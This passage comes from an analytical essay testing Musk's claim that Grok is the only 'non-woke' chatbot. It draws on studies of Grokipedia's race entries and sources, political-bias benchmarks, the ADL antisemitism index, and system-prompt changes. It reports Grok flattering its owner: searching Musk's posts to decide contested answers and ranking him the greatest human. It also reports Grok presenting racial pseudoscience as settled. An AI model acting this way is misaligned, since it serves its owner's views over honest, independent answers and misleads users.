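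The blogger Malcolm Pollack called Grokipedia's version "refreshingly frank" in *New Kid In Town* (Pollack, 2025). In the comments, a reader who had skimmed the entry found it accurate "but biased". Pollack took this to mean that the entry reported only truths that supported a preferred position, and suggested that people often mistake a change of mind in response to evidence for bias. That defence works if Grok reached its conclusion after considering the evidence on both sides, but an entry that left out the opposing evidence would mislead even if every sentence in it were true.

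### Neighbouring entries and their sources

The Guardian's *White nationalist talking points and racial pseudoscience*, from November 2025, quotes Grokipedia entries that deal with race and intelligence, though it doesn't discuss the main entry on the subject. The entry on white nationalism defines racial realism as "the acknowledgment of innate group differences in traits like intelligence and behavior". The word "acknowledgment" treats these innate differences as fact, while the main entry calls them contentious.

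Grokipedia's entry on eugenics accuses critics of denying "robust evidence of genetic heritability" in intelligence. That evidence is strong for differences within a population, but it doesn't show that differences between populations are genetic. The entry on race claims that genetic evidence "bolsters race realism". To support such claims, Grokipedia cites a 2002 study in which Noah Rosenberg and colleagues sorted people into clusters by genetic similarity. Such clusters reflect shared ancestry and don't measure ability. Rosenberg told The Guardian that the study agrees with decades of research that "does not support such biological concepts of race".

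Salter's argument also appears in Grokipedia. The entry on racial nationalism claims that preserving distinct racial gene pools maximises "individuals' inclusive fitness", and the entry on the neo-Nazi slogan the "fourteen words" uses similar reasoning. Bird told The Guardian that the racial nationalism entry was "a completely selective kind of fun house mirror world" of recent biology. Grok has treated the argument as respectable science in three settings: these Grokipedia entries, its recommendation of Salter on X, and the high ratings from its Fast versions. The original exchange was therefore probably not a one-off.

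The Guardian's examples come from an encyclopedia of more than 800,000 entries, and the article doesn't estimate how common such passages are. xAI responded to the newspaper's questions only with an apparently automated message, "Legacy Media Lies."

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia entries, nearly the whole site, within days of the launch. They counted 42 citations of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, and 34 of the conspiracy site InfoWars. Wikipedia cited neither. EDMO's *Elon Musk's latest move* lists a further 107 citations of VDARE, a white supremacist site, from the same research. These numbers are tiny for an encyclopedia of that size, and the counts don't show whether a citation supports a claim or documents what extremists believe.

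The spread of poor sources is more worrying. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5 per cent of Grokipedia's entries cited at least one site on Wikipedia's blacklist, compared with 0.6 per cent of the matching Wikipedia articles. Among entries without a label saying that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, the figures were 11.7 and 0.9 per cent. Wikipedia's list is disputed. DiResta reports in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, wants it to drop its "source blacklists", and that other conservatives agree. Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikipedia's parent foundation. But the researchers got a similar result when they used outside ratings of websites. Very low-quality sources made up three times as large a share of citations in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia.

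The evidence on Grokipedia's use of academic sources is mixed. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among the 100 that Grokipedia cites most, compared with two on Wikipedia's list. However, *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared pairs of articles from the two encyclopedias and found that Grokipedia usually gave academic work a smaller share of its citations than Wikipedia did. In a sample of 200 core topics from September 2026, this was true of 88 per cent of the pairs. Neither study shows which papers Grok used for race and intelligence.

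All the quotations above come from Grokipedia's first version and may since have been changed or removed. xAI released a second version on 21 November 2025, and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found that the average entry in a sample of 1,394 shrank from about 15,500 words to 6,500.

### Where Grok was franker than its rivals, and where it overreached

The clearest sign that Grok is unusually frank about race is indirect and comes from research on bias in language models. Many models link race with ability even when nobody asks them to. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found that 17 of 19 models rated people as more intelligent when a text gave them Asian names. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) examined whether models admit to such influences in their written reasoning. In a university admissions task, both Grok and OpenAI's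 GPT-4.1 favoured applicants they took to be from minorities. Grok was no fairer, but its reasoning revealed the influence of race more often. It mentioned race in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1.

There is much less evidence that Grok states facts about IQ that its rivals withhold. Grokipedia gives average scores, which a candid answer would include even if they are unwelcome, but Wikipedia reports score differences too. Grokipedia differs mainly in leaving open whether genes help explain those differences. That would be candid if the entry also explained how weak the direct genetic evidence is. Grokipedia's entry on white nationalism is not candid, because it presents innate differences as established.

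In the "good scientist" conversation, Grok's first response was the best one. Grok used the Nobel figures to sort people by race and gender, and its caveats came too late to help. It could have just reported the figures and explained that they can't identify a good scientist. The Fast models' ratings of about 70 to 75 for the Salter-style statement overstate the scientific support for a political argument and contain no suppressed fact. Because the researchers had asked for only a number, a user would have had no way to see why the models rated the statement that highly.

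## Musk's claim that Grok is the only "non-woke" chatbot, and what tests show

xAI began releasing a test version of Grok 4.20 in February 2026, and Musk promoted it with screenshots. "Grok 4.20 is BASED," he wrote on 17 February, using internet slang for not caring whom one offends. He called it "the only AI that doesn't equivocate when asked if America is on stolen land" and dismissed the others as "weak sauce", as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'* reported. Grok's answer was "No". According to Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, ChatGPT's "short answer" was "yes", Claude also ended up at "yes", and Gemini called the matter "complex". So two of the three rivals did take a position, but it was the opposite of Grok's.

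Musk also shared a comparison of the chatbots' answers to a yes-or-no question about whether Trump is racist. Grok said no, and the other three declined to choose. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, another post compared their answers on whether Trump had been right to authorise the strike. Grok said yes, ChatGPT said no, and Claude and Gemini said the question was too nuanced for a yes or no. Katie Miller, a podcast host who had advised Musk's government cost-cutting team, wrote that this made it clear which AI the armed forces should use.

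An xAI spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence" and that the "woke mind virus" had lobotomised every other major model. OpenAI replied that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses showed detectable political bias. That figure depends on how OpenAI defines bias. If it covers all traffic, it is a poor measure of bias in answers to political questions, since most people ask ChatGPT about other things.

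### What a one-word answer is worth

A one-word answer is more definite than a long one, but it is more truthful only if one word can answer the question. "Is America on stolen land?" combines a historical question, how the United States got its territory, with a legal and moral one, whether that was theft. A bare "yes" or "no" leaves out both this distinction and the mixed history. Tribes sold some land by treaty, often under pressure, and the government seized other land outright. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the United States owed the Sioux compensation for taking the Black Hills.

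One-word answers would work just as badly for race and IQ, because nobody knows enough to say simply "yes" or "no" when asked whether genes help cause the average score gap. The questions in these screenshots weren't simple either, though Musk's supporters have a fair complaint when a chatbot says "it's complicated" about a question that is simple.

Some X users objected under Musk's post. One preferred the longer reply from Claude Opus 4.6, calling it the "most factual and balanced", and thought Grok sounded like "a US Redditor who wants to pick a fight with me". Another asked, "so wrong is based now?" Andy Bloch posted a different answer that Grok had just given him and congratulated Musk on "manipulating your AI". Neither Musk's screenshot nor Bloch's proves much, because Bloch may have used an older version and chatbots' answers vary.

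### The attacks on Claude

Five days before the "stolen land" post, Musk had accused Claude of racial hostility. He replied to an announcement by its maker, Anthropic, that it had raised $30 billion, writing, "Your AI hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men." Fox Business reported in *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'* that it could not immediately reach Anthropic, and the company doesn't seem to have answered the charge directly. In January, when Musk predicted that Anthropic would become "Misanthropic", Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character, responded with humour, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic’s AI Ethics Push* (2026).

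In early March, a user asked Claude to describe "white pride" in one word and got "Racism", while "black pride" got "Empowerment". When someone called Claude racist, Musk wrote "Yes", and his post drew more than 13 million views in under seven hours. Garcia, in *Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, slammed by Elon Musk for anti-white responses*, reported that Blaze News, a conservative site, had got the same two answers, and "heritage" for "brown pride". Musk's example was genuine, but it is poor evidence of hostility to white people. White supremacists have long used "white pride" as a slogan, while "black pride" grew out of opposition to discrimination. A columnist in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) wrote that the argument had "the strength of a cigarette paper". The one-word limit also kept Claude from explaining how the two phrases differ.

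A blogger's experiment in late 2025 offers better evidence for something like Musk's charge. When forced to choose whose lives to save, Claude models gave far less weight to white people's lives than to those of other groups, while Grok 4 Fast treated the races about equally. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked South Asians highest, which doesn't fit what Musk said about Asians. Critics of such experiments have also found that an OpenAI model weighted all lives equally once it could answer "neutral".

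Fox News drew attention to an older Anthropic experiment on how race affected a model's treatment of students. The model disfavoured black students by 3 per cent when asked a plain question, but favoured them by 7 per cent when the prompt also told it to avoid discrimination and to reason before answering. The correction went too far, much as Google's did with Gemini's pictures. Grok may have the same problem, since it favoured minority applicants in a university admissions test, as GPT-4.1 did.

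Musk is not a neutral judge of how chatbots handle race. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that he had posted about race almost daily in recent months. In one post he called white people "a rapidly dying minority".

Musk's tone towards Anthropic changed when it became a customer. In May he leased it a supercomputer and said that "nobody set off my evil detector" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). In July he admitted he had been "clearly wrong about Anthropic" (Washington Examiner, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*), but he meant its commercial and technical prospects. By November Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX (IBTimes UK, 2026, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*). Neither of Musk's remarks dealt with Claude's answers on race.

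### How xAI's prompts moved Grok's politics

In September 2025 The New York Times published a test of how xAI had steered Grok. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used the API and attached the system prompts xAI had used at different dates, which largely recreated the chatbot's earlier behaviour.

By the 11 July 2025 version, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Discrimination is the survey topic closest to race and IQ, so xAI's changes did not make Grok more conservative wherever race was involved.

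The reporters also asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. According to The Decoder, the May version replied that it couldn't say "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, which contained the "politically incorrect" instruction, Grok said that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". Two weeks earlier, Musk had denounced the opposite answer, which included the claim that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier. Several studies support that claim.

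The business version of Grok, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. So the public Grok's rightward slant came largely from instructions that xAI had added. Survey questions are mostly about opinions, so the test shows the direction in which the answers shifted, but not whether they became more accurate.

### Whether Grok's verdicts differ from its rivals'

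Manny Rayner, a researcher at the University of South Australia, came closer to testing accuracy. Dolan (2025) reported in *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding*, an article for the science news site PsyPost, that Rayner gave ten statements to Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek. The statements formed five opposed pairs, such as that the Earth is 6,000 years old and that it is about 4.5 billion years old. For each statement, the models had to argue that it was true, argue that it was false, or decline to take a position. They also had to cite evidence and state their confidence.

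All five models gave the same answer on nine of the ten statements. They differed only on whether life is likely to arise quickly on Earth-like planets, which scientists don't know. Grok agreed that human emissions are warming the climate and that Trump is a "chronic liar".

On these subjects, at least, Grok stated no conclusions that its rivals withheld. But several of the statements were easy, and the prompt told each model to act as an "evidence-focused assistant", which may have made Grok more careful than it is on X. The topics Dolan lists don't include race. Rayner accepted a friend's criticism that he had measured how liberal Grok was, not how "woke".

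Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart has suggested that such similarities arise because companies train chatbots to be honest, harmless and fair, aims that he argues overlap with progressive morality. If he is right, a chatbot can lean left without anyone trying to suppress conservative views, and xAI may struggle to remove that lean without weakening one of those aims.

Broader tests usually find that Grok's rivals lean left, as Musk says, but their results for Grok differ. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-played scenarios and scored them from −100, the most conservative, to +100, the most liberal. Seven averaged between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, close enough to zero that the difference could be chance, but its scores varied nearly four times as much as those of most other models, so some of its answers were strongly partisan despite the near-neutral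 average.

Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI, found in 2025 that all the leading models it tested were left of centre on 2,500 political statements. Claude Opus 4 was the nearest to neutral, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). That November, Anthropic, which makes Claude, compared how models handled matching requests from the left and the right. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it ranked Grok above its own model. The high scores for Gemini and Claude contradict the claim that Grok is the only fair chatbot. Grok's score also contradicts the caricature of it as a propaganda machine.

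A chatbot's political lean doesn't necessarily make it worse at other work. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used Grok 4.1 Fast and three other models to label partisanship in the news. All four models' labels matched those of human coders about as well as the labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o did.

Two audits also found a slant in Grokipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 politicians and found that nine in ten Republicans' entries read as more conservative than Wikipedia's, as did about half of Democrats'. Republicans in races that Musk had funded were treated no more favourably than other Republicans. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, four AI judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased overall, but found that Wikipedia favoured socially liberal politicians.

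### The Anti-Defamation League's ranking

Grok came last of six models in an index that the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) published in January 2026. It scored 21 out of 100, compared with 80 for Claude, according to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. The ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats between August and October 2025, after xAI's July repairs. The researchers tried to behave like ordinary users. They tested the models on anti-Jewish tropes, anti-Zionist claims and extremist theories, using survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, document summaries and images.

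A model had to "detect and educate against harmful or false theories" to do well, according to the scoring rule that Gizmodo quoted. JNS reported that models scored higher for refusing a request and explaining why, and lower for complying.

A defender of candour could object to the words "harmful or false", because a claim can be harmful and true. Applied to race and IQ, that rule might penalise a chatbot for correctly stating the average score gap. The ADL also marked models down for summarising a hateful document without a rebuttal, although a reader might only want to know what the document said. And people dispute where opposition to Zionism becomes antisemitism, so the scores for anti-Zionist claims depend partly on the ADL's politics.

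These objections don't excuse Grok when the claim is false. The Holocaust happened and Jews don't control the financial system, so a truth-seeking chatbot should say so. The same rule applied to all six models, and Grok still finished 59 points behind Claude. But a model could lose points either by agreeing with a falsehood or by leaving out a rebuttal, so the score doesn't measure how often Grok endorsed antisemitic claims.

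### Looking up Musk's opinions, and contradicting him

In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering contested questions. The Decoder reported that Simon Willison had reproduced the behaviour. When one user asked for a one-word answer on which side Grok supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, Grok searched Musk's account for posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, according to its log. It ran similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango. If the user asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok consulted a wider range of sources and set out arguments for both sides.

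The system prompt did not tell Grok to look for Musk's views. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but was made by xAI, so it searched for the views of Musk or the company. xAI said this was not the policy it wanted "for a truth-seeking AI". On 15 July, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and promised to fix the underlying model.

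Grok continued to favour Musk. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history’s greatest human* (2025) reported that Grok ranked him as the world's top human being in November 2025. The Decoder later tried a demonstration in which models picked their favourite person from Gandhi and four technology executives. In ten runs, nearly every other model chose Gandhi, while Grok 4.1 Fast always chose Musk and cited his role at xAI. Grok's reasoning closely resembles what xAI had described in July, although the demonstration may not have used xAI's new prompt.

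The question in the 2026 screenshots had to be answered by picking a side in one word, like the questions that had led Grok 4 to check Musk's posts. The screenshots don't show whether Grok 4.20 also checked them.

Yet Grok has often contradicted Musk. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Grok told users he was not a good person, citing misinformation and labour practices at his companies. In November 2026, Grok both agreed with Musk and embarrassed him when he asked it to check a meme about slavery from an account called VladTheInflator. Grok rated the meme's claims "mostly accurate". *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) describes the meme as playing down the Atlantic slave trade and spreading racist myths about slavery in Africa.

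Another user then asked whether Musk had been replying to a Nazi account. Grok said "Yes", quoted the account's posts praising Nazis and Hitler's views, and added that Musk had replied to it and reposted it before. This answer was more convincing than the one about the meme because readers could check the quotations.

### What the tests mean for Musk's argument

The Times's test shows that xAI moved Grok's answers to the right by adding instructions, and that Grok resembled ChatGPT without them. This contradicts the assumption behind Musk's argument, that Grok is free of the political pressure that distorts its rivals. Grok 4's searches for Musk's views also put pressure on its answers, even if xAI didn't intend it.

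Musk also assumes that removing political pressure makes a chatbot more accurate. Rayner found Grok only about as accurate as its rivals where the facts were clear. The July prompt moved Grok away from a research-backed answer on political violence. Neither result shows how the prompts affected Grok's accuracy on race and IQ.

xAI's best reply builds on Musk's old complaint that chatbots pick up "woke" views from their training text. On this view, the similarity between ChatGPT and Grok without its prompts is a sign of the shared bias, and xAI's instructions are a counterweight. *PoliticsBench* offers some support, since Grok's average was the closest to zero of the eight models. xAI could add that Grok still calls Trump a liar and confirms unflattering facts about Musk, so the company has not simply replaced one orthodoxy with another.

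That is a reasonable argument for correcting a chatbot, but making it means admitting that xAI steers Grok. It also requires evidence that the corrections make Grok's answers more accurate. Political neutrality isn't evidence of accuracy. A chatbot that gave the midpoint between the two ages of the Earth in Rayner's test would favor neither side, but it would be wrong by more than two billion years. To support its claim, xAI would need to test Grok on questions with known answers before and after each correction, and Musk's screenshots don't show such tests.
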